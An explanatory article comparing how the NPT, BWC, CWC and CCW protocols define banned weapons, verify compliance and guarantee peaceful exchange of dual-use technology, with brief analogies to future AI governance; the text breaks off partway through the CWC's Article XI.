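# Weapons treaties that protect peaceful science: the NPT, BWC, CWC and CCW protocols compared, with lessons for AI

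## Four treaties and the problem of two uses

Several of the main arms control treaties ban or restrict a weapon while protecting civil use of the technology behind it, sometimes with a promise of help. A treaty of this kind is a dual-track treaty, and the clause that protects civil use or promises exchange is its peaceful-use guarantee. Four examples are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which covers some conventional weapons through separate protocols.

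The treaties have this double job because the underlying technology is dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and weapons purposes. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium in which the fissile isotope, uranium-235, makes up less than 5 per cent. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to that level can also enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent suited to a bomb. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for new fuel or for a warhead. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow anthrax. Thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in some inks and dyes, is one chemical step away from mustard gas. Surgeons use lasers to repair retinas, but according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail.

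A total ban on technology with both civil and military uses would outlaw nuclear power stations, vaccines and pesticides as well as weapons, and few governments would sign it. Free trade in the technology would let any buyer assemble most of a weapons programme while claiming a civil purpose. The four treaties fall between these two policies and differ in how much they restrict.

Artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty. In November 2026, British diplomats told the CWC's members that AI offers opportunities for peaceful chemistry and for verification, and could also change the nature and prevalence of the chemical threat (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Governments that want limits on the most capable AI systems will have to decide how much access to offer the countries that accept those limits,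 the same decision weapons negotiators have faced since the 1960s.

### The four treaties

The NPT dates from 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970 (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It had 191 parties in May 2026 (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). The treaty treats its parties unequally. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty does not forbid these five to own nuclear weapons, but they undertake not to transfer them or help anyone else get them, and to negotiate in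 good faith on disarmament. Every other member undertakes not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. No article bans the use of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance, but Article III obliges only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept its inspections. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, though any of them may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Four countries outside the five also have nuclear weapons: India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

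The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, was the first international treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026), the convention's small secretariat, counts 189 states parties and four signatories, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190 parties. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer, keep or stockpile biological and toxin weapons, and in effect they may not use them either. The same rule applies to every member, but the convention has no body to check compliance. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. Russia complained in 2022 about American activities in Ukraine,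 and the Council rejected its request for an inquiry. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositary governments, ran an enormous offensive programme after ratifying. Talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. A working group on strengthening the convention held its ninth session in August 2026 and is to finish in December, according to Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, wants both a proper institution and a verification regime, which are still only proposals.

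The CWC is the youngest of the four treaties and the most thoroughly policed. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, lists 193 states that have ratified it, one that has only signed and three that have done neither. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they hold. Whether the ban covers a chemical depends on the purpose for which someone holds it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students, describes how this work starts from the declarations that members file about their own plants. Inspectors visit declared military and industrial sites to check that the declarations are accurate. They can also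 carry out a challenge inspection at a member's request and investigate alleged use, with a network of outside laboratories to analyse the samples. Three lists, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW monitors a chemical. Roughly, they cover chemicals with little or no peaceful use, those that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use, and those that industry makes in bulk. The members' declared stockpiles are gone, but that does not rule out undeclared stocks or new use. At the November 2026 conference, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and asked Sudan to investigate allegations against it. Britain is an interested party, although it could cite the OPCW secretariat's endorsement of the methods in Ukraine's national report.

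The CCW, which states concluded in Geneva on 10 October 1980 and which came into force on 2 December 1983, is a framework. The convention proper contains general rules on such things as scope, joining and amendment, and the restrictions on weapons are in protocols, each with its own membership. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* put the membership at 128 in March 2025, with these totals for the protocols:

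| Protocol | Subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Weapons whose fragments do not show on X-rays | 121 |
| II | Mines, booby-traps and similar devices | 96 |
| Amended II | The same devices, under stricter rules of 1996 | 107 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 111 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 99 |

Most of these rules restrict how an army uses a weapon but leave it free to own one. Protocol IV, of 1995, goes a little further by banning the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. It does not ban developing or stockpiling them, as FAS notes, and other military lasers remain lawful even though they may blind someone by accident. None of the protocols has an inspectorate, but some have their own meetings. The CCW Amended Protocol II Annual Conference's *Final document* (2025) records that the parties to the amended mines protocol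 hold a conference every year under its Article 13.

A broader ban does not necessarily come with stronger inspection. The BWC prohibits almost all activity involving biological weapons but has no inspectors, whereas the NPT leaves five countries with nuclear weapons and subjects the civil nuclear industry of nearly every other country to inspection. Inspection supports the peaceful-use guarantee because suppliers can share technology with more confidence when someone will notice its misuse.

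### Joining, reviewing, checking

A country becomes a state party to a treaty, and takes on its obligations in full, by ratifying it after signing or by acceding later without having signed. The CCW's term for a state party is High Contracting Party. Signing alone does not make a country a member; Egypt, for example, signed the CCW on 10 April 1981 and still has not ratified it.

Every few years the parties hold a review conference to assess how the treaty is working. NPT parties have met about every five years since 1975, and the BWC's tenth review conference is due in 2027. These conferences usually decide by consensus, so a text passes if no party formally objects, and a single government can block it. NPT review conferences use consensus by custom. Article VIII provides for the reviews but does not specify how they make decisions, and elsewhere the treaty allows a majority of parties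 to decide on extending it. CWC members can take a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, so a single government has less power to block decisions.

The NPT review of May 2026 ended without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) argues that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran, which has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and insists that its programme is civilian. The conference's president did not name the country or countries that had blocked agreement. The NPT remains in force despite the failed review, but experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) think it has less legitimacy.

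In October 2026, a UN resolution called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross counted 163 states behind it. At the CCW's review conference the next month, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", since governments now have two years to produce something and a binding protocol remains possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports her disappointment that procedural quarrels had kept the conference from reviewing the existing rules. The consensus rule limits changes to peaceful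 exchange in the same way, because one party's objection can block a majority that wants a firmer promise of access or a tighter condition on it.

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. A state tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then check the state's figures against what they find, take measurements and samples, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell later whether anyone has moved anything. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion of material from peaceful use, but inspectors cannot physically prevent it. The system also depends on access. By May 2026, AP reported, Iran had still not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Safeguards are also a condition of trade. Under Article III, no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon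 state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards.

An export control is a national rule that requires a company to get a licence before it ships listed goods or know-how abroad. Exporting states coordinate their lists through informal supplier groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods. None of the four treaties created these groups, and most treaty members do not belong to them. A state that refuses a licence will usually say that it is carrying out the ban, but the would-be buyer may see a broken promise of exchange.

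### Three claims about the guarantee

On the most favourable view, a peaceful-use guarantee encourages countries to join a weapons treaty and exercise restraint. A country without the weapon permanently gives up the option of having it and, under the NPT and the CWC, opens its civil industry to foreign inspectors. Secure access to the technology is part of what it receives in return. If that is right, such countries should have insisted on the guarantee during negotiations, and those that later received reactors, training or equipment should have been less inclined to seek weapons. The membership figures are consistent with this view but don't prove it. The NPT, BWC and CWC each have around 190 parties, while the CCW, which has narrower exchange clauses, has 128. But the CCW's lower membership may also reflect its coverage of mines and incendiaries, which many armies want to keep, and a government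 may join any of the four treaties chiefly because it wants limits on its neighbours.

Another claim is that the guarantee spreads the capability to build weapons. Foreign help leaves behind trained engineers, working plants and sometimes usable material, all of which would help a later government build a weapon sooner if it decided to. Some governments may build up civil capability partly to keep that option open, a practice called hedging. On this view, a guarantee can weaken the ban it accompanies, and countries that received more help should be more likely to have sought or built weapons.

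Others think the guarantee has changed little despite its broad promise. NPT parties undertake to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange", but the clause sets no quantity, deadline or budget. Rich suppliers keep their export controls, assistance funds stay small, and countries trade in reactors, medicines and chemicals roughly as they would without the treaty clauses.

More than one of these can be true, for different treaties or in different decades. A guarantee might have won signatures in 1968 and delivered very little afterwards. But spreading capability and changing little do conflict, because a programme that made no difference to what a country could do cannot also have brought it closer to a bomb.

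No single kind of evidence can decide among the three. Treaty texts show what governments agreed to do, but not whether they did it. Negotiating records show what delegations demanded and what they conceded, though a delegate who calls a clause indispensable may be bluffing. Diplomatic disputes show how governments interpret the promise when keeping it requires them to give something up. Programme records of budgets, fellowships and shipments show what was delivered, but not what a country would have bought or learned without the treaty. Case histories can trace how a civil programme became a military one, but historians tend to write about the countries where this happened. Statistical studies correct for that by comparing many countries. However, a government that already wants a weapon has reason to seek civil help, so a correlation between civil help and weapons programmes may reveal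 little about the effect of that help.

The record is thinner for AI because no treaty of this type has decades of membership, inspections and disputes behind it. Official texts and draft agreements can show what governments have endorsed and what scholars have proposed, and comparative studies can test whether AI resembles uranium, pathogens or chemicals in the ways that made the older provisions workable.

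## How the treaty texts define what is banned

A treaty that bans a weapon and protects the technology behind it needs a rule for telling the two apart. The BWC and the CWC define what is banned by purpose, so the same substance can be lawful for one use and banned for another. The NPT bans an object, the nuclear explosive device, and puts the material that could go into one under inspection. Under Protocol IV of the CCW, the legality of a laser weapon depends on what its makers designed it to do. A peaceful-use guarantee can protect only what falls outside the ban, so a vague definition leaves the scope of both the ban and the guarantee open to dispute.

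### Purpose: biological and chemical weapons

The first paragraph of Article I of the BWC bans microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including protection and disease prevention. It does not list specific diseases. The ban applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus assembled in a laboratory as well as one from a sick animal. The second paragraph bans the hardware of germ warfare: weapons, equipment and delivery systems that someone has designed for spreading these agents or toxins in war or for other hostile ends.

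Under Article I of the BWC, a vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax because it needs the bacterium to test an anthrax vaccine. The article sets no numerical limit, but the laboratory would struggle to justify several tonnes. Because the article also allows "protective" purposes, an army's scientists may grow dangerous agents to test masks and detectors.

Two decades later, the drafters of the CWC used the same idea in more detail. Article II(1), as printed in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, defines chemical weapons in three parts. The important part for civil industry covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to make them), which count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. The other two parts cover munitions specifically designed to do harm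 by releasing such chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for direct use with those munitions.

Under the CWC, each part of a chemical weapon counts as a chemical weapon even without the others. The OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet last revised in 2000, explains that a definition limited to complete weapons would miss both ingredients of a binary shell, which may hold one non-lethal chemical until a soldier adds another shortly before firing.

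A toxic chemical, in the CWC's sense, is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Many ordinary industrial products meet that description. What separates the lawful ones from the weapons is the general purpose criterion, a rule that bans a substance by the purpose for which someone holds it and not by its name. The CWC does not define a chemical weapons purpose. Article II(9) lists the purposes that remain lawful, and a toxic chemical intended for anything else is a weapon:

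- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The military exemption lets an army keep toxic rocket fuel, because the army uses it for propulsion and not as a poison. The law enforcement exemption is more troublesome. A riot control agent is an unscheduled chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use one on a crowd, but Article I forbids its use as a method of warfare, so the legality of a tear gas grenade depends on who uses it and where. Britain's complaint about Russian conduct in Ukraine concerned this rule. Article II does not define law enforcement. Article III requires members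 to declare the name and chemical structure of each agent they hold for riot control, but not the quantity, so it is hard for outsiders to compare the stock with what a police force needs.

### A drum of thiodiglycol

A 200-litre drum of thiodiglycol, an ink and dye ingredient that is one chemical step from mustard gas, weighs roughly 240 kilograms. Haz-Map, a database of workplace chemicals, also lists uses in paper, varnish and special rubbers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (1988) called the easy availability of such chemicals a major obstacle to stopping the spread of chemical weapons, and reprinted a trade advertisement for thiodiglycol.

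Suppose an ink company in a CWC member state buys a drum of thiodiglycol. The drum is lawful because the company's purpose is industrial, ink makers use thiodiglycol, and one drum is a plausible quantity for a factory. If the army then takes the unopened drum to a depot where it intends to make mustard gas, the drum becomes a chemical weapon under Article II(1), even if the army has no shells to fill.

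Other cases depend on type and quantity:

- A defence laboratory may have a good reason to hold thiodiglycol. Mustard gas breaks down into it, so chemists who test soil for traces of mustard need a reference sample. But they need grams, and a whole drum would be hard to reconcile with that protective purpose.
- An ink company that uses two drums a year and stores 200 has a suitable type of chemical in an unsuitable quantity.
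- If the company stored mustard gas itself, the type would be wrong in any quantity, because nobody makes ink from it.

Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can compare a factory's purchases with its output of ink and ask where any missing drums went. Type and quantity are therefore the main evidence of purpose. They are also separate conditions of the exemption, so an honest ink maker with an absurdly large stock would still fall outside its wording.

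Working out how a treaty's definitions apply to a real industry takes some effort. While the CWC was under negotiation, SIPRI and Pugwash asked fourteen experts to analyse how the draft would apply to a single chemical, thiodiglycol, and their findings filled eleven chapters.

### What the schedules add to the purpose test

The OPCW uses the CWC's schedules to decide where to look first, because no inspectorate could investigate the purpose behind every toxic chemical in world trade. The OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018) lists sulfur mustard (mustard gas) in Schedule 1 and thiodiglycol in Schedule 2.

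The criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* explain the difference. A chemical belongs in Schedule 1 if it has little or no permitted use and a strong connection with weapons, for example because armies have used it, because it closely resembles a listed agent, or because it is one final production step away from becoming one. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, because they are toxic or important as precursors, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for risky chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that is now an ingredient in many commercial products. These criteria are guidelines for member states, so placing a chemical in a schedule still involves judgement.

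The CWC imposes declarations, inspections and trade limits on scheduled chemicals, but mostly above set thresholds. Under Part VII of its Verification Annex, a plant has to declare thiodiglycol only if it produces, processes or consumes more than one tonne in a year. One drum is about a quarter of that, so the ink company does not have to declare it, and OPCW inspectors would probably never see it. The army's drum is just as far below the threshold but is still a chemical weapon. According to the OPCW annex, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is on none of the three schedules, but a shell filled with it is a chemical weapon.

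The lists can cover many chemicals because a single entry may name a core structure and several side groups, and every possible combination then counts as listed. The *Handbook on Chemicals* page of India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a total of 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members declared between 1997 and 2023, including 84 new additions to Schedule 1. The lists can also lag behind weapons development. According to Costanzi Research, members agreed only in November 2019 to add a group of previously unlisted chemicals to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020. The group included Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. Until then, a laboratory could make a Novichok agent without triggering the controls on scheduled chemicals, but a government that held one as a weapon was already breaking the treaty.

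As India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Fundamental Provisions*, the verification rules also cover plants that make "discrete organic chemicals" not on the treaty's lists. These chemicals are a very broad class of carbon compounds, and a plant that makes them may be able to switch from a harmless product to a harmful one.

The CWC does use a number instead of judgement in one place, its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. Members must declare and eventually destroy these facilities, but the definition excludes any plant that can make less than one tonne a year of the chemicals in question. The purpose test still applies to whatever such a plant produces.

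### Devices and material: the NPT

The NPT's central ban applies regardless of purpose. Articles I and II, in the text UNODA publishes, cover "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The second category includes a charge for digging a canal, since it could also serve as a warhead. Under Article V, non-nuclear-weapon states were to receive the benefits of nuclear explosions for engineering without holding the devices. The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon or specify when work on components becomes "manufacture", and it does not ban enrichment or reprocessing.

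Article III of the NPT focuses on nuclear material because making it takes large plants, while a bomb is easy to hide. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all its peaceful nuclear activities, which it does through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Source material is mainly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material is plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium.

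Other countries accept much narrower safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states offer the IAEA a list of civil facilities to choose from. In its findings for 2024, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency vouched only for these states' nuclear material "in selected facilities". India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on specified items.

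The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, which leaves a gap even in a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) gives submarine propulsion as an example of a military activity that the treaty does not forbid. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for that use if it promises not to make explosives with it and agrees on arrangements with the agency. The older agreements on specified items are stricter here because they rule out any military purpose.

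#### Counting the material

Material accountancy works like stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator divides a plant into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and periodically counts what is there. The IAEA then checks the books and the stock for itself. The figure of interest is the material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between what the books show and what the count finds:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

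PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 800 and ships out 790. Its books show 110 kilograms at the end of the year. If the measured stock is 107 kilograms, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

Missing material does not necessarily mean theft. Where the stock consists of separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. With liquids and powders, some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent, as one standard deviation, when a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its material accounts. For 800 kilograms, that is 8 kilograms, so the missing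 3 kilograms would be unremarkable.

Eight kilograms is also the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. In a plant of this size, ordinary measurement error could hide the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium, so the agency backs up the accounts with seals and cameras. Some large plants also use near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps a running inventory and inspectors can check the balance more than once a year.

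The significant quantity varies with the material, as does the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
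| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

These figures influence how often inspectors visit, and not everyone accepts them. People often misread the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be very expensive for a chronically underfunded agency. Although the threshold is a technical judgement, changing it has become a political matter among the states that would have to pay for the extra inspections.

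#### What the Additional Protocol adds

Checking a state's nuclear accounts, even good ones, cannot reveal material that was never recorded in them. In the 1990s the IAEA had to respond to the discovery of undeclared material at undeclared sites in some countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Those agreements already covered all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, but routine inspections focused on declared sites. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol.

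A state that concludes an additional protocol must tell the agency much more. It reports on its uranium mines and ore-processing plants, which come too early in the fuel cycle for ordinary accounting, and on material the agency had exempted. It also reports trade in specified equipment and declares workshops that make centrifuge parts, even if they handle no uranium. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to places outside the usual measuring points, often at short notice.

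For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities, as it first did in 1999. But each state decides whether to conclude an additional protocol, and if a state has not, the agency can vouch only for the material that state has declared.

### Design: blinding lasers

Armies already use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. The CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Protocol IV, 1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only purpose in combat or one of several. It also forbids transferring them to anyone.

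The CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. If a soldier fires a laser at a tank's magnifying sight and blinds the gunner behind it, the protocol does not necessarily prohibit the attack. The ban also does not cover lasers that only dazzle people for a few minutes.

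Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with visual acuity below 20/200 using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand at 20 feet to read what someone with normal sight can read at 200. On a literal reading, destroying only one eye would not qualify. Article 2 partly makes up for these exclusions by requiring armies to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness whenever they use laser systems, including training their forces.

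The protocol on blinding laser weapons does not ban their production, but Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, considers it an important achievement, partly because soldiers have almost no defence against these weapons. He also writes that it was the first time the humanitarian law of armed conflict had banned both the use and the transfer of a specific weapon. Surgical and industrial lasers need no exemption because the ban applies only to laser weapons.

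### Verification, new technology and evasion

Purpose tests work best when technology changes. The BWC opened for signature before anyone could order synthetic DNA from a supplier, yet Article I covers an engineered microbe without amendment. The NPT's focus on material has also lasted, because a nuclear explosive still needs one of a few heavy elements, but it has needed a supplement. The treaty's categories of material leave out neptunium and americium, which form in reactors, so in 1999 the IAEA's board set up a scheme to monitor them, relying partly on information that states volunteer. The board judged the risk from neptunium to be considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium to be practically nil at the time. Protocol IV covers lasers developed after 1995, but not weapons that blind people by other means.

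The NPT's rule is by far the easiest to check, because inspectors can weigh and measure material without judging anyone's motives. The IAEA also maps the routes by which a country could obtain bomb material, and its definition of this analysis excludes any judgement about the country's intentions. Protocol IV has no inspectors, and the best evidence of what a weapon was designed to do will usually be in the files of the manufacturer or the army that ordered it.

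The standard criticism of purpose tests is that intentions are hard to verify. An encyclopedia article, *Biological Weapons Convention*, says a disadvantage of the BWC's approach is that it blurs the line between defensive and offensive research. The OPCW fact sheet likewise notes that dual-use chemicals are harder to classify than sarin, which has virtually no peaceful use. The problem is worse in biology, where quantity is weaker evidence because a government with one vial of anthrax can grow a large stock when it wants one, which it can't do with a chemical such as thiodiglycol.

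Lists go out of date, which is a good reason to define a ban by purpose. The Novichok agents were listed late, and a ban that covered only named chemicals would have left them lawful for decades and shown weapons designers which compounds to avoid. But defining the ban by purpose does not make intentions easier to verify. The CWC uses a purpose test to define the ban and separate lists to direct the inspectors. The BWC has a similar test but no lists or inspectors, and its difficulties with verification probably come more from this lack than from the wording of Article I.

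Each rule can be evaded in its own way. An army can describe a blinding laser as an anti-sensor weapon. A government can hide a biological or chemical weapons programme behind vaccine or pesticide work if the types and quantities look normal. An NPT member can hide nuclear material from the IAEA. It can also follow the rules while it builds up enriched uranium under safeguards, then leave the treaty on three months' notice. The IAEA estimates that a state with highly enriched uranium metal, working facilities and the other parts of a bomb already in place would need seven to ten days to make the metal components.

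## What the treaty texts promise on peaceful exchange

Members of the NPT, BWC and CWC have promised to let each other carry on with civil nuclear power, biology and chemistry, and to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Drafters have used similar phrases for the promise to share since 1968, and small changes in the wording affect what a country can ask for. Two of the CCW's protocols have a similar clause on a narrower subject.

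Drafters have built these clauses from five elements:

- a right left untouched: parties keep their freedom to use the technology for civil ends
- a duty to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of goods and knowledge
- a rule against hampering: parties must carry out the treaty without holding back economic or technological development
- a limit on the trade restrictions that members may keep against each other
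- a condition that ties the benefits to the ban, so that nobody can use the guarantee as cover for a weapon.

The table gives the article that contains each element. It includes a convention of 1977 on environmental modification, which borrowed the same wording.

| Treaty | Right left untouched | Fullest possible exchange | No hampering | Limit on trade restrictions | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
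| NPT (1968) | IV(1) | IV(2) | III(3), for safeguards only | None | In conformity with Articles I and II |
| BWC (1972) | None stated | X(1) | X(2) | None | Peaceful purposes, in accordance with the convention |
| Environmental modification convention (1977) | III(1) | III(2), information only | None | None | Peaceful purposes |
| CWC, civil chemistry (1993) | VI(1), XI(2)(a) | XI(2)(b) | VI(11), XI(1) | XI(2)(c) to (e) | Purposes not prohibited, subject to the convention |
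| CWC, protection (1993) | X(2) | X(3) | None | None | Purposes not prohibited |
| CCW Amended Protocol II (1996) | None | 11(1) | None | 11(1), mine clearance equipment only | Technical help under 11(7) excludes weapons technology |
| CCW Protocol V (2003) | None | 8(4) | None | 8(4), clearance equipment only | No weapons-related technology |

The CCW's framework convention has no exchange clause, and neither do Protocols I, III and IV or the original Protocol II.

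### The nuclear wording of 1968

Article IV(1) of the NPT, in UNODA's text, protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided they respect the ban in Articles I and II. The word "inalienable" suggests that the right existed before the treaty, which helps a country that wants to build its own plant. The right doesn't entitle that country to anyone else's technology, and governments still disagree about whether it covers enrichment.

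Article IV(2) gives parties a claim on other countries. All parties "undertake to facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials, and scientific and technological information for peaceful nuclear energy, and all have a right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful nuclear applications further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article V adds a separate promise about peaceful nuclear explosions. The preamble even offers all parties the technological by-products of the nuclear powers' work on explosive devices, for peaceful use.

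The NPT's rule against hampering peaceful nuclear development appears in Article III(3) and applies only to safeguards. A country could cite this rule to object to inspections that stopped its reactor for weeks, but not to another country's refusal to sell it a reactor.

The condition in Article IV(1) leaves out Article III, on safeguards. On a literal reading, a country that breaks its safeguards agreement without trying to make or acquire an explosive keeps its right to nuclear energy. The 2010 review conference partly closed this gap. According to the documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the conference's review of the treaty reaffirmed the right "in conformity with articles I, II, III and IV". The review has little authority, because the conference only took note of it and a footnote made it the president's own responsibility.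 But the parties formally adopted a list of follow-on actions, two of which (Actions 39 and 51) apply the same four-article condition to transfers of nuclear technology.

The same two actions urge parties to eliminate "undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty". The treaty doesn't limit trade restrictions, and this wording is a weak substitute for a limit because an exporting government can say that its own constraints aren't undue. An agreed action plan doesn't amend the NPT, though it may influence how parties interpret it.

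### Biology and the environment

Article X of the BWC, as quoted in UNODA's *International Cooperation and Assistance*, repeats the NPT's wording on peaceful use and applies it to biological agents and toxins. Members in a position to do so must also cooperate in applying biological discoveries to disease prevention or other peaceful ends.

The BWC omits the NPT's inalienable right, so a member that grows bacteria for vaccines relies on Article I not banning it. It also omits the NPT's references to discrimination and to developing areas. But its rule against hampering is wider than the NPT's. Article X(2) applies the rule to the implementation of the whole convention and expressly mentions international exchange of agents, toxins and processing equipment. This is more useful to a buyer than the NPT's version, because it covers export controls that a government says it is using to carry out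 the BWC. The exchange must still accord with the rest of the convention, including Article III, which forbids members to transfer biological weapons or help anyone acquire them.

Drafters next borrowed this language for the Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use of Environmental Modification Techniques, which opened for signature in 1977. It bans deliberately manipulating natural processes, such as the weather, to cause widespread, long-lasting or severe damage to another party. Farmers and water authorities also seed clouds to bring rain, so the drafters again had a civil use to protect. Article III provides that the convention "shall not hinder" peaceful use, and the parties again undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange.

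This time the exchange covers only scientific and technological information. A member suffering from drought could ask for another member's data on cloud seeding, but would have no claim to the aircraft or chemicals. The text also restores the reference to developing areas and requires members in a position to do so to contribute to wider economic and scientific cooperation on the environment.

The CCW of 1980 did not include the formula. Under its original mines protocol, the parties to a conflict only had to try to agree, once the fighting was over, on information and help for removing mines.

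### The chemical convention and trade restrictions

The CWC has by far the most detailed guarantee, divided between two articles. Article VI(1) of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives each member the right to make, keep, transfer and use toxic chemicals for purposes the convention does not prohibit. When it verifies compliance, the OPCW must avoid "undue intrusion" into permitted chemical work and protect confidential information, which matters to companies with trade secrets.

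Article XI deals with economic and technological development more generally. Its first paragraph requires members to implement the whole convention without hampering development or cooperation in permitted chemistry, the same rule that Article VI(11) applies to verification. The second paragraph lists what members may do and what they owe each other:

- (a) They may research, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals, alone or together.
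- (b) They undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and information for permitted purposes.
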